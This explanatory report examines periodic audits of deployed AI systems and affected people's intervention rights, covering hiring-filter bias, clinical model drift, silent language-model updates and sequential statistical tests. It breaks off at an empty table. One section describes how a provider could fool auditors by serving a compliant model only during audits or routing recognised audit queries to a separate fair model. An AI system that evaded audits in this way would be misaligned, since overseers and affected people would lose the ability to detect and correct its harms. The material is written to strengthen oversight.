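# Periodic Audits of AI Systems and the Right of Affected People to Intervene

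## What are periodic audits and intervention rights, and what would they add to prior certification?

In a periodic audit, an auditor evaluates an AI system against stated criteria while it is in use, and repeats the evaluation at fixed intervals or after set events. An intervention right is a legal or contractual power to contest, correct, halt or reverse what a system does. Researchers and some lawmakers propose adding both to prior certification, in which the maker or an outside body checks that a system meets set requirements before anyone sells or uses it. They argue that a system can pass this check and later produce outcomes that nobody intended. The people affected by those outcomes, such as rejected job applicants or benefit claimants, seldom helped choose or test the system.

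### A hiring filter that passed its tests

The company pymetrics sold employers a filter for job applicants. For each filter, 50 to 100 of the employer's strong performers in a job typically played a set of online games that measure traits such as appetite for risk and processing speed. pymetrics trained a model to distinguish their gameplay from that of other people in its database. Applicants then played the same games, and the model either recommended them or did not.

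Before releasing a model, pymetrics tested it on a separate sample, usually of more than 10,000 past players, with the protected groups in equal proportion. The model had to satisfy the four-fifths rule from US federal guidelines on employee selection. The rule divides a group's selection rate by that of the group selected at the highest rate, and a result below 0.8 invites scrutiny for discrimination. *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* describes an outside audit of this procedure by Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues in summer 2020. They read the source code and tried, without success, to get a biased model past the checks by altering the training data. They found that pymetrics did what it promised on the points they examined.

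Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, looked instead at what the filter did to real applicants. Their records cover 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. Across all positions, the models recommended 58.3% of applications from White applicants and 52.5% of those from Black applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which is above the 0.8 threshold for adverse impact. But among individual positions with enough data, 10.62% had an adverse impact on Black applicants, meaning a ratio below 0.8 and a gap too large to be explained by chance. These positions received about 40,000 applications from Black applicants, a quarter of all the applications Black applicants submitted. If the models had recommended Black applicants for these positions at the rate of the most-selected group, they would have recommended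 another 11,513 applications.

Pooling jobs hides such gaps because gaps in opposite directions cancel out. Suppose a system recommends 60 of 100 White applicants and 30 of 100 Black applicants for one job, and 40 of 100 White applicants and 65 of 100 Black applicants for another. The ratios are 0.50 for the first job and 0.62 for the second (this time against White applicants), so both fail. When the two jobs are pooled, the rates are 50% and 47.5%, a ratio of 0.95.

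The study shows a gap between results in testing and results in use. It does not show that any model got worse with time, and neither paper settles the cause of the gap. One likely contributor is that pymetrics balanced its test sample by group, whereas real applicants selected themselves. Another is that pymetrics searched for a version of each model that would pass the rule, which makes a pass weaker evidence than the same score on data not used in the search. Raghavan and Kim (2024), in *Limitations of the “Four-Fifths” Rule*, raise this kind of concern about tests that were made for judging past decisions and that developers now optimise for. Adverse impact can start an investigation, but it does not prove a breach of the law. Bommasani and colleagues also had no measure of how well any applicant would have done the job, and most applicants did not report their race. Harver, which owns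 pymetrics, did not respond to a request for comment, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’*.

Annual audits would not have caught the problem if they had pooled the data, as pymetrics's researchers did. The company re-tested its models on real applicants, and its researchers published an analysis of live results that found nothing of concern because of this pooling.

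### From the developer to the affected person

Several organisations stand between a model and the person it affects, in this case a job applicant. The developer builds the model, and the provider puts a system on the market under its own name; pymetrics was both. The deployer uses the system in its work. Here the deployer was the employer, which also chose the employees whom the model learned to imitate. On average, the models did not recommend 41.8% of applications. Bommasani and colleagues treat that as rejection because a position drew some 2,400 applications, too many for a recruiter to read. Applicants could not see that 42 of the models served more than one company, so rejection by one employer could also mean rejection by another.

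Many AI supply chains are longer. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) describes a market in which a few companies supply general-purpose models to millions of downstream systems, and the firms that build those systems may be held responsible for failures in parts they do not control. The paper gives the example of Belo, an Argentine financial start-up that lost access to Anthropic's Claude models without warning and could appeal only through an online form. Little testing covers the downstream systems. The paper cites a count in which over 57% of measures for responsible AI target the model and only 3% target the full system.

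"End-of-chain intervention" means action by, or on behalf of, the person at the far end of this sequence. It is not an established legal term. The nearest published wording is Marsh's reference to "a long chain of actions, technologies, and decisions" behind every AI output, in the campaign group AlgorithmWatch's *Why we need to audit algorithms and AI from end to end*.

### Audit, certification and monitoring

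ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international standard vocabulary for testing and certification, defines an audit broadly, as a process of gathering information about an object and judging objectively how far it meets requirements set beforehand. Many AI researchers use the word to mean a search for harm. Hartmann, Laranjeira de Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing the Regulatory Gap*, count as an audit any empirical study that compares a system's behaviour with what people expect of it and looks for behaviour that could hurt someone. The two kinds of audit can reach different verdicts on the same system. Wilson and colleagues agreed in advance not to question pymetrics's choice of the four-fifths rule, so their audit could show whether the company applied the rule correctly, but not whether the rule was sufficient.

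Conformity assessment is the European Union's legal form of prior certification for products, including high-risk AI systems. The standards body defines the term as a demonstration that an object fulfils specified requirements and sets no time limit, but the law requires the assessment before sale. Post-market monitoring is the provider's own collection and analysis of data on how its system performs after release, as in pymetrics's yearly re-testing. A periodic audit examines some of the same things, but it happens at intervals and, in most proposals, is done by someone other than the provider. The boundary between periodic audits and ongoing monitoring is already blurring. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a set of proposals for auditing the leading AI companies, recommends that auditors automate their procedures where they can, so that checking can run continuously as systems change.

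Writers also classify audits by who conducts them, but the terms are misleading because standards bodies and AI researchers define the categories differently.

| Who audits | ISO/IEC | Hartmann and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| The provider's own staff | First party | First party |
| A consultant working for the provider and under its control | First party | Second party |
| A customer, such as an employer buying the system | Second party | No clear category |
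| A paid auditor outside the provider's control, with no interest as a user | Third party | Second party |
| A researcher or journalist with no contract with the provider | Third party | Third party |

The audit of pymetrics falls into the disputed row. The company funded it through a grant to Northeastern University, paid before it saw the findings so that it could not make the money depend on a good result. It looks like a third-party audit under the ISO/IEC test, which is based on control, but Hartmann and colleagues classify audits by contract, and this one had a contract. The standards also differ from each other. The ISO/IEC vocabulary gives regulators that protect consumers as an example of a second party, while ISO's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026) list statutory and regulatory audits under third party. A law that requires only a "third-party audit" therefore leaves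 open, among other things, whether a paid auditor counts as independent.

Audits also differ in what the auditor examines. The ISO guidelines cover an organisation's procedures, including its policies, its records and how it assigns responsibility. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) distinguishes such "process audits" from "technology-oriented audits" of the system itself. Wilson and colleagues did some of each, reviewing the code, a checklist of more than 100 questions that a pymetrics data scientist had to complete, and the sign-off by a second data scientist. They thought these safeguards reasonable, though nothing in the software would have stopped an employee from uploading an untested model. They excluded the yearly re-testing on live applicants from their audit. The later study counted outcomes but contains little about procedures. Groves (2024), in *Code & conduct*,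 a report for the Ada Lovelace Institute, argues that an audit should cover both and should recur throughout a system's life, since a tool that looks fair in the laboratory may discriminate once people use it in a particular setting.

### Four kinds of intervention

An outcome audit produces figures about groups, which are of limited use to someone who has just been rejected. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) makes this point about New York City's Local Law 144, which requires a yearly bias audit of hiring tools. The audit reports selection rates and impact ratios, but a candidate who wants to contest a rejection needs to know which decision and which factor to challenge. A candidate who sees only one rejection, in turn, cannot detect a pattern across thousands. Audits and intervention rights therefore give different information to different people.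 Intervention rights can be divided into four kinds, from the weakest to the strongest.

The weakest right is to be told that a system is in use and to receive reasons for its decision. The pymetrics applicant might learn that a model scored the games and which features of play counted against the application. This right does not change the decision, but the stronger rights are hard to use without it, because people do not contest a system they do not know about.

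An intervention right lets a person contest one decision and have a human review it. It comes mainly from data-protection law. A regulator's paper, *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), explains that Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, lets people in certain cases demand human intervention after a wholly automated decision. This right differs from human oversight, which EDPS (2025), the data-protection supervisor for the EU's own institutions, defines as the active involvement of a human operator who monitors the system and can step in. That operator ordinarily works for the deployer and may never hear from the person affected. A successful challenge corrects one outcome but leaves the model running for everyone else.

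A person may instead be able to trigger an investigation by complaining to an authority that can demand records and look at the whole pattern. The complaint can then lead to the kind of statistical analysis an auditor does. With position-by-position data, a regulator could have seen in the pymetrics records what no applicant could. But the complainant does not control the process, and the authority may decline to act. The remaining option is a lawsuit. *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening* (Hale, 2026) reports on one in California, in which the plaintiff accuses the personnel-software company Workday of screening him out of more than 100 jobs before employers had considered him.

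The strongest kind of intervention is to halt the system or reverse what it has done. Engineers call a return to an earlier version a rollback, and the word can also cover undoing past decisions. Some of this was technically possible in the pymetrics case. The models give the same output for the same input, and the company had stored the applicants' game results, so Bommasani and colleagues could have a sample of past applicants scored again by 495 models. A corrected model could in principle re-score the people whom a faulty one had turned away, but if others had since taken the jobs, the remedy would have to be compensation or some other form of redress.

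### The Weizenbaum Institute's proposal

Audits and intervention rights mostly developed under separate laws. Auditing came to AI from product safety, the inspection of management systems and, as Hartmann and colleagues note, field experiments that government economists devised to detect racial discrimination in housing. The right to challenge an automated decision came from data protection. Proposals that join the two are fairly recent. One of the fuller ones is *Harmonised Standards and Conformity Assessments in the AI Act*, a position paper by Berendt, Danos and colleagues (2025), which the Weizenbaum Institute in Berlin published that November. It starts from the fact that the EU's AI Act lets the providers of most high-risk systems assess these themselves before sale, and it makes five recommendations to the German government.

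The recommendations include mandatory audits by outside bodies for all high-risk systems, "not only ex-post but ex-ante", meaning before release as well as after. Audits would be repeated because systems and their surroundings change. For example, hate-speech detectors encounter new slurs, and markets shift under credit-scoring models. A central register would make the audit results available to authorities, affected people and, where appropriate, the public. Affected communities would take part in the audits, with public money for pilot projects, on the reasoning that people who live with a system notice harms that technical tests miss. Public money would also go to ombudsperson offices and to civil-society groups that help people bring complaints, since the right to complain doesn't protect people who can't afford to use it. The last recommendation is to fund seats for academics and civil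 society on the industry-dominated bodies that write the technical standards.

The paper would keep prior certification and make it stricter. In a white paper expressing the industry's view, pymetrics (2023) wrote that an AI audit should work like the safety tests of a new car before anyone drives it. Berendt and colleagues point to the inspections that cars also undergo for as long as they stay on the road.

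The paper proposes more than its evidence supports. It cites a welfare-fraud system in Rotterdam that singled out people on low incomes. Outsiders exposed that system's faults, which supports the case for outside scrutiny. The paper also cites the litigation against Workday, but the court there only allowed age-discrimination claims to go forward as a collective action and made no finding of bias. Two of the nine authors work for TÜV Informationstechnik, a testing company of the kind that would gain business from compulsory audits. The authors acknowledge that an outside audit cannot guarantee that a system is safe.

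The Weizenbaum paper's only formal recommendation under the heading of periodic re-auditing is the register. The paper does not specify how often audits should take place, what events should trigger one, or what should happen to a system that fails. Groves found the same omission about consequences in New York's law, which requires employers to publish the results of a bias audit but not to correct or withdraw a biased tool. The paper's provisions on redress cover complaints, legal help and collective claims. They would strengthen the two middle kinds of intervention, but they do not establish who, if anyone, could switch off a harmful system.

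## How do AI systems change after approval, and how can an auditor detect it?

How often an auditor should recheck a system depends on how quickly systems go wrong and how many cases the auditor needs to detect the problem. Researchers use "drift" to mean a change over time in a system's inputs, surroundings or behaviour that makes earlier test results unreliable. Drift can happen even if nobody alters the system.

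### How an approved system goes wrong

An AI system's inputs can change after approval. A model that predicts illness from blood tests depends on the machines that analyse the blood. *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare* describes how predictions can fail when a laboratory switches hardware, a new treatment protocol is introduced, or a disease becomes more or less common. The study's interviewees commonly reported such problems.

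A system can also alter the records that people later use to judge it. Suppose a hospital model predicts that a patient will need intensive care within a day. The ward team treats the patient at once, the patient recovers, and the records show a false alarm. Effective treatment therefore makes the model look less accurate, and a developer who retrains it on these records will train it to rate such patients as low risk.

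Developers also change systems on purpose, sometimes with unforeseen effects. Around 2017, one of the formulas that ranked posts in Facebook's News Feed gave an emoji "reaction" five times the weight of a "like". *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) reports that the company's own data scientists found that posts drawing the angry emoji were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. Facebook did not detect the problem until 2019.

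When an upstream supplier changes a model, the deployer may never hear of it. The Chinese company DeepSeek has offered several successive versions of a model under the name "deepseek-chat" since May 2024. DeepSeek did record an upgrade in its changelog, but *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) uses the case to show why a name is poor evidence of what a customer is getting. The paper uses the term "silent update" for changes that a provider makes without telling the public which version changed and when.

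New uses bring failures that earlier tests did not cover. In *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026) mention Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which users goaded into posting abuse in 2016. They also point out that teachers plan lessons with the same models that programmers use to write code, so a good average score may hide poor results in one of these uses.

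People who work with a system may respond to it in ways its designers did not expect. Researchers documented discrimination in how ride-sharing drivers accepted or declined passengers' requests. Platforms later changed what drivers could see of a request. Mejia and Parker then found no discrimination at that stage, but they did find it in the cancellations drivers made after accepting. An auditor who repeated only the original test would have reported that the problem had gone.

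### What follow-up studies have measured

In *Validation is not enough*, Kopanitsa (2026) followed four AI systems in a large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months after release. All four had met their acceptance criteria, and nobody changed the models, their input definitions or their decision thresholds during the study. Each system made between 68,000 and 1.24 million predictions.

Kopanitsa measured how well a model ranks patients and how well it is calibrated. The AUROC measures ranking as the probability that the model gives a patient who has the outcome a higher score than one who does not. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. In a well-calibrated model, the stated risks match the actual rates, so about 20% of the patients given a 20% risk have the outcome. The ideal calibration slope is 1. A lower slope means that the model's high risks are too high and its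 low risks are too low.

| System | AUROC: before release / months 0–5 / later | Calibration slope: before release / months 0–5 / later |
|---|---|---|
| A: deterioration on the ward | 0.82 / 0.81 / 0.78 | 1.01 / 0.88 / 0.71 |
| B: sepsis | 0.80 / 0.79 / 0.75 | 0.99 / 0.86 / 0.69 |
| C: diagnostic support | 0.84 / 0.83 / 0.82 | 1.02 / 0.93 / 0.85 |
| D: outcome risk from scans | 0.86 / 0.83 / 0.79 | 1.03 / 0.95 / 0.89 |

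In the first six months, systems A and B hardly changed how they ranked patients, but their predicted risks were already diverging from actual outcomes. An auditor who checked only the AUROC would have noticed the problem late. The decline coincided with missing and delayed inputs, such as recent vital signs and laboratory values still pending when the model ran, and had little to do with changes in patient demographics.

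An overly favourable test before release could explain part of the first drop, but not why performance kept falling after month six. Feedback is harder to rule out because systems A and B, whose calibration worsened most, were the two that prompted staff to act, through an escalation list and a real-time alert. Successful treatment would produce the same pattern in the records. The study covers one organisation and reports associations, so it cannot separate these explanations.

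*High Time for Pathology AI* reports that Vela and colleagues found degradation over time in 91% of 128 combinations of models and data sets from several fields. This figure is often cited in the debate, but the paper adds that it does not estimate the share of pathology tools that will degrade. The paper treats drift as a risk that may not occur.

The best-known gap in medicine between an AI system's test results and its performance in use probably wasn't caused by drift. In 2018 Epic, an American health-records company, released a sepsis model that hundreds of hospitals adopted. Epic reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83. In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan checked the model on 38,455 admissions and found an AUROC of 0.63. At the alert level they used, the model caught a third of sepsis cases, and 12% of its alerts were correct. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of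 Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) pooled three outside studies covering 922,754 patients and found an AUROC of 0.65.

One likely reason is that the model used antibiotic orders as a predictor, so it partly detected what doctors already suspected. Epic released a new version in 2022. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital encounters at four American health systems and found AUROCs from 0.82 to 0.92. But the score threshold for catching 60% of cases ranged from 14 to 37 across sites, and at those thresholds only 13% to 26% of flagged patients developed sepsis. More than 100 organisations were still using the original model in August 2025. The first audit of a system that behaves so differently across sites should come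 soon after installation, before it drifts.

For language models, the main concern is that the supplier may change or withdraw the model. Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, asked models from five providers whether to invest, and how much, in start-ups whose founders differed only in gender, origin and university. Facchini ran the audit in September 2025 and repeated it in September and October 2026, with 248,400 queries in all. By the second round, the providers had retired two of the four models from 2025 and withdrawn a third from the channel used for the audit. The fourth was still on sale under the same name, but its preference for graduates of elite universities had shrunk by about a fifth.

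Founders from elite universities received more money in all 16 runs. So the 2025 audit was still right about the direction of the preference a year later, though its numbers no longer described any model on offer. The decisions were simulated, and only one model could be compared under an unchanged name.

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) gives an idea of how common undisclosed changes are. For more than four months, researchers sent hourly queries to 189 endpoints, the addresses at which providers serve their models. Each time, they recorded the probabilities that the model assigned to a single next token, roughly a word. They identified 37 suspected changes at 29 endpoints belonging to seven of the ten providers. They had no confirmed list of changes to check this count against, and a shift in probabilities may make no difference to users.

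Outsiders can seldom tell from documents whether an AI system has changed since approval. Of the nine model providers Abraham and Bucknall examined, seven published quantitative safety results. None gave outsiders the information to match an answer from the live service to the evaluation of the model that produced it.

### An audit as a hypothesis test

An auditor who returns to a system has to decide whether a difference from the last result is real or due to chance. Cen and Alur propose treating an audit as a hypothesis test. They express the requirement as a function g, and a system f complies if g(f) ≤ 0. For example, g might be the gap between two groups' selection rates minus the largest gap the rules allow.

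The auditor starts from a null hypothesis, normally that the system complies, and rejects it only if the evidence against it is strong enough. The auditor needs a decision rule, fixed in advance, and a tolerance, which is the highest acceptable probability of wrongly finding that a compliant system does not comply. The auditor also needs assumptions about where the cases came from, for instance that they are a random sample of this year's applicants.

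The choice of null hypothesis determines who bears the burden of proof. If the auditor presumes compliance, a provider benefits from handing over little data, because a small sample rarely justifies an accusation. Presuming non-compliance instead gives the provider a reason to supply enough data to clear itself. Cen and Alur criticise New York's hiring law because its rules require a "statistically significant" audit without naming the null hypothesis. A test can reject a null hypothesis but cannot confirm one, so under a presumption of compliance even a perfectly fair tool could not produce the required result. For the same reason, "no significant bias found" may mean only that the sample was small.

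The tests an auditor can run depend on what the auditor can access. Training data can reveal that a group is missing or poorly represented, but developers can build very different models from the same data. The training procedure shows what the developer trained the system to optimize, and would have exposed Facebook's fivefold weighting. The model's "skeleton", its architecture without the learned parameters, shows how the components fit together but, like the training data and procedure, does not show how the finished system behaves.

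Cen and Alur regard black-box access as the minimum an auditor needs to detect such changes. With it, the auditor chooses inputs and observes the outputs. Access to the probabilities behind each answer, or to the model's internal parameters, allows closer inspection. An auditor cannot establish from black-box queries what the developers intended, and often cannot tell why the system failed.

Sending the same queries every month is a good way to catch drift caused by a silent update, but it will not catch drift caused by a change in inputs, because an unchanged model gives the same answers to the same questions. Kopanitsa's four systems would presumably have passed a rerun of their original tests throughout their decline. To find that kind of failure, an auditor needs recent records from actual use, including what happened to the people concerned. Those outcomes can take one to three days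 to arrive for system A and two to eight weeks for system C.

### How many cases an auditor needs

Suppose a system wrongly rejects 10% of one group and 13% of another. For the usual 5% significance level and 80% power (an 80% chance of detecting a gap that exists), the standard formula for the number of cases in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

With p₁ = 0.10 and p₂ = 0.13, n is about 1,770. The same formula works for comparing last year's error rate with this year's. Because the formula divides by the square of the gap, detecting a small difference takes a large sample.

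| Error rates to tell apart | Cases needed per group |
|---|---|
| 10% and 20% | about 200 |
| 10% and 13% | about 1,770 |
| 10% and 11.5% | about 6,690 |
| 10% and 11% | about 14,750 |

Minorities are the hardest to protect in this way. If a group makes up 5% of the people a system judges, a random sample needs about 35,400 people to include 1,770 members of the group. The pymetrics filter received about 2,400 applications per position. If a tenth of these came from one group, an audit of a single position could reliably detect only gaps in recommendation rates of roughly ten percentage points or more. An auditor therefore has to choose between pooling jobs, which can hide gaps that run in opposite directions, and testing each job separately, which misses modest gaps.

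### Fixed intervals and event triggers

With yearly audits, a fault that starts at a random time continues for an average of six months before the next audit. Suppose a welfare agency's system decides 100,000 claims a year, and a fault raises wrongful refusals from 10% to 13% of claims. The system would wrongly refuse 250 more people a month, or an average of 1,500 before the next audit. Quarterly audits would reduce that average to 375.

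These figures assume that the first audit after the fault begins detects it. At 80% power, one audit in five misses the fault, which then runs for another year. Allowing for missed faults, the average wait under yearly audits is nine months, during which 2,250 people are wrongly refused. The nine months exclude the time needed to analyse the data and repair the system.

Sampling evenly from the whole year also weakens the test. If the fault began in July, half of the cases predate it, so the measured error rate is 11.5% and detecting the fault takes about 6,690 cases instead of 1,770. Pooling months hides a recent fault much as pooling jobs hid the gaps in the hiring data, so the sample should come mainly from the latest weeks.

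The alternative is to audit after specified events. Facchini argues that re-audits should follow changes to the model, that providers should have to announce these changes, and that every response should record the version that produced it. Providers currently promise between zero and six months' notice, and they missed the promised period in both cases Facchini could check. Abraham and Bucknall propose an audit when a system's capabilities change, when its behaviour shifts measurably, or when a component is replaced. Components include safety filters and the standing instructions given to a model, which a provider can change without altering the model itself. For pathology, *High Time for Pathology AI* calls for assessing the impact of new scanners, staining methods, software and workflows, and for a new validation where warranted. It also recommends setting warning and suspension thresholds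 in advance and having a rollback plan for each update.

An event can trigger an audit only if somebody notices it. Facchini's proposal would not have helped Kopanitsa's hospitals, where no model changed and the inputs deteriorated gradually. Cheap automatic monitoring can help detect both events and gradual deterioration. Hospitals can count missing inputs as they occur, without waiting for patients' outcomes. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* describes several studies that use CUSUM charts, which add up small deviations from the expected value and raise an alarm when the total passes a limit. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) presents a method that detects subtle changes in language models from a service's answers alone, at about a thirtieth of the cost of alternatives, and demonstrates it on 131 endpoints.

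Such monitors detect changes whether or not they are harmful. In *Towards Regulatable AI Systems*, Shen, Tao and colleagues (2023) give the example of a self-driving system, which may need to adapt if newer cars accelerate differently but can probably ignore their different colours. They also warn that engineers who watch many measures at once may be overwhelmed by false alarms. A sensible arrangement would use monitoring and announced updates to trigger extra audits, and keep audits at fixed intervals to catch changes that both miss.

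### Why repeated tests mislead

More frequent auditing raises the chance of a false alarm. A test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of flagging a compliant system. If an auditor runs twelve independent monthly tests on such a system, the chance of at least one false alarm in the year is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%.

The usual fix, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% among the tests, so each month's test uses a level of about 0.4%. To tell 10% from 13% with the same power, the auditor then needs about 3,100 cases per group each month instead of 1,770. The correction also requires knowing the number of tests beforehand. Nobody knows that number for a system that may stay in use for years, and Cen and Alur list this among the unsolved difficulties of their approach. Adding cases to one sample and stopping as soon as the result looks significant is just as misleading as repeating the test without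 a correction.

### Testing by betting

Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, offer a method that allows the auditor to look after every case. They imagine a sceptic who bets that the system is unfair. The sceptic starts with a wealth of 1 and, before each new pair of decisions (one from each group), chooses a stake λ. The wealth then changes as follows:

new wealth = old wealth × [1 + λ × (result for group B − result for group A)]

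Suppose the result is 1 for a wrongful rejection and 0 for a correct decision, and λ is 0.5. If only the person from group B suffers an error, the wealth grows by half. If only the person from group A does, it halves, and otherwise it stays the same. When the two groups have equal error rates, gains and losses are equally likely and the average multiplier is 1, so the sceptic cannot expect to profit. If group B suffers more errors, the wealth tends to grow with a suitable stake.

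The auditor declares the system unfair once the wealth reaches 1/α, where α is the accepted risk of a false alarm. For a risk of 5%, the threshold is 20. Suppose that in the pairs that change the wealth, the errors fall on B, B, A and then B eight times in a row. The wealth rises from 1 to 1.5 and then 2.25, and falls to 1.125. It reaches 19.2 after the tenth of these pairs and 28.8 after the eleventh, when the auditor can stop.

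Ville's inequality explains why the auditor may check the results at any time. In a fair game, a sceptic who starts with 1 unit can't end with more than 1 on average, whatever rule they use for stopping. If they had a better than one-in-twenty chance of ever reaching 20, they could beat that average by stopping at 20. The 5% limit on false alarms therefore covers the whole audit, however often the auditor looks, whereas an ordinary test has a 5% risk at each look.

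One gain and one loss at λ = 0.5 reduce the sceptic's wealth from 1 to 0.75, so large constant bets use up the wealth when the gap is small. Chugg and colleagues use a rule that adjusts each stake according to the earlier results. With the best possible stake, detecting the gap between 10% and 13% would take roughly 1,400 pairs on average, and detecting one between 10% and 20% would take roughly 160. The fixed-size tests needed 1,770 and 200. The auditor has to learn the right stake during the test, which takes additional cases, and individual runs vary a good deal. Still, the method stops soonest where the disparity is largest, and it can continue collecting evidence after a fixed-size test would have ended without a finding.

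Chugg and colleagues tried the betting test on credit, census and health-insurance data. Repeating an ordinary test without correction sometimes reached a result sooner, but in those cases it flagged fair models as unfair more than half the time. A corrected version was slower than the betting test. In another experiment, they replaced a fair model with an unfair one after 400 steps, and the betting test detected the switch without exceeding its limit on false alarms. Their guarantee of eventual detection applies if the disparity persists, so the test may miss a brief one.

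Regulators may not want to act on every tiny difference, so the auditor can set a tolerated gap. The auditor then splits the starting wealth between two bets, one that group A fares worse by more than this gap and one that group B does, and raises the threshold for each to 2/α. If the audit budget runs out before the wealth reaches the threshold, the auditor can draw one random number to decide the result. With a wealth of 12 and a threshold of 20, for example, the auditor would declare the system unfair with a probability of 60%. This keeps the false-alarm rate within its limit, but a regulator would have trouble defending it in court.

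Bharti, Pal and Sulam (2026), in *Global Sequential Testing for Multi-Stream Auditing*, extend the method to many groups or sites. With ten hospitals, the standard correction raises each one's threshold from 20 to 200, which leaves the combined evidence unused if all ten have a slight problem. If each hospital's wealth is 1.5, the product is about 58, well above 20. But multiplying fails when only one hospital has a problem. If its wealth is 150 and the other nine are at 0.5, the product is only 0.3. Bharti and colleagues construct a test that balances different ways of combining the evidence and works reasonably well in both situations.

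The same kind of accumulating evidence can reveal silent updates. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) applies it to a model's answers to a fixed set of prompts. A separate question is whether an update made a disparity better or worse. *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating* (2026) tests methods for answering this question against population-level changes in disparity that the researchers know or can closely approximate. It finds that some methods give more definite verdicts but also more wrong ones.

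### Audits that a firm can see coming

These calculations assume that the auditor sees the system as it normally runs. Cen and Alur say one advantage of black-box audits is that their results faithfully reflect how an AI system behaves in practice, though they later name manipulation as an open problem. Vadlamani and colleagues cite as precedents Volkswagen's diesel cars, which ran cleanly when their software detected an emissions test, and a 1990s accusation by the company Pendragon that Sun Microsystems had engineered its results on a Pendragon speed benchmark.

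A firm that knows it will be audited every December can pass each audit by running a compliant version that month and a cheaper, worse one for the rest of the year. An inspector who came in a random month would catch it eleven times out of twelve, provided the test was sound. With an online model, the firm may not need to know the date, since it could recognise the auditor's account or style of question and send the auditor's queries to a different model. None of the nine providers that Abraham and Bucknall studied discloses in its responses how it routes queries.

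One line of research hides from the provider which cases the auditor is checking. In *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026), the provider has to give its decisions on a large set of cases. The auditor then retrieves some of them through private information retrieval, a cryptographic technique for fetching entries from a database without its owner learning which ones. Suppose the audit uses 250 people from a disadvantaged group, and the provider wants to raise their acceptance rate by ten percentage points. It has to falsify 25 decisions if it knows who they are, but about 500 if they are hidden among 5,000, which leaves far more false decisions for a later check to find.

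*Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) relies on what the auditor already knows about the right answers. If the platform's responses differ too much from those answers, the auditor suspects manipulation. It is hard to set a threshold that catches manipulation without accusing honest platforms whose models make mistakes. The researchers acknowledge that a platform can still change its model for the worse after the audit.

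Both methods make it harder to lie during an audit, but neither shows that the audited model is the one that decides real cases. A provider could answer every audit query with a separate model that is fair. To detect this, an auditor has to compare the audit answers with decisions that real people received. The firm usually keeps those records, but the people affected may hold copies that it cannot alter. Outsiders could also test the system unannounced, though six of the nine providers in Abraham and Bucknall's sample have terms of service that restrict benchmarking or could discourage it. Abraham and Bucknall propose a legal safe harbour for benchmarking in the public interest.

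## Is it better to check an AI system before or after release?

A check before release can prevent harm, while a later check can use evidence that did not exist earlier. Economists have studied a general form of this choice since at least the 1980s. A government can set safety rules and verify that firms follow them, or it can let victims sue and rely on the threat of damages. *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983) identifies four factors that determine which approach works better: who knows more about the risk, whether the firm could pay for the harm, whether victims would sue, and what each approach costs to run.

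### Safety rules and lawsuits

Liability works better when firms understand their risks better than officials do, because a firm that expects to pay for harm will look for the cheapest way to prevent it. Safety rules work better when a firm could not pay for the harm or victims are unlikely to sue, since the threat of damages is then too weak. Shavell thought the law broadly follows this logic, leaving typical accidents mainly to the courts and directly regulating serious hazards to health and the environment.

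A provider usually knows its AI system better than any official does, which favours liability. But a job applicant rejected by the system seldom has enough evidence to sue, which favours safety rules. And if the system drifts after release, neither the provider nor the regulator could have known the full risk beforehand.

Shavell (2012), in *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation*, compares running costs using the example of sprinklers in restaurants. A sprinkler system costs $2,000 and cuts the risk of a fire from 4% to 1%. A fire does $100,000 of harm, so the system prevents $3,000 of expected harm. Checking whether a restaurant has sprinklers costs $500. A regulator that inspects every restaurant spends $500 on each. A court checks only restaurants that have had a fire, so if every restaurant has sprinklers, the average cost per restaurant is 1%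 of $500, or $5. Owners do install them, because otherwise they face a 4% chance of paying $100,000.

Random inspections narrow the cost gap between inspections and lawsuits. With a fine of $100,000, inspecting 2% of restaurants is just enough to make sprinklers worth buying, and it costs $10 per restaurant. Lawsuits are still cheaper because sprinklers reduce the number of fires that courts have to examine, while the regulator has to keep inspecting 2% of restaurants no matter how many comply.

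The advantage depends on victims suing and owners being able to pay. If fewer than half of the fires led to a lawsuit, expected damages would fall below $2,000 and owners would not install sprinklers. An owner with only $40,000 would face expected damages of $1,600 and make the same choice. If an inspection were certain, a fine of just over $2,000 could persuade that owner to install them. Shavell accepts that such problems can make regulation preferable, and concludes that society should generally use both liability and regulation. Shavell (1984) reaches the same conclusion in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, using a model in which regulators know too little about risks and some injurers escape paying.

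### Separating the rule from the check

Much of this debate treats safety rules as rules that officials check before harm occurs. In *Regulating Algorithms*, Gillis, Nelson and Spiess (2025) distinguish the stage a rule covers from when someone checks compliance. A rule can cover a model's inputs and design before training, the trained model before release, or the outcomes after release. An authority can check compliance only at that stage or later, which leaves six possible combinations of stage and timing.

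| What the rule covers | Checked before training | Checked before release | Checked after release |
|---|---|---|---|
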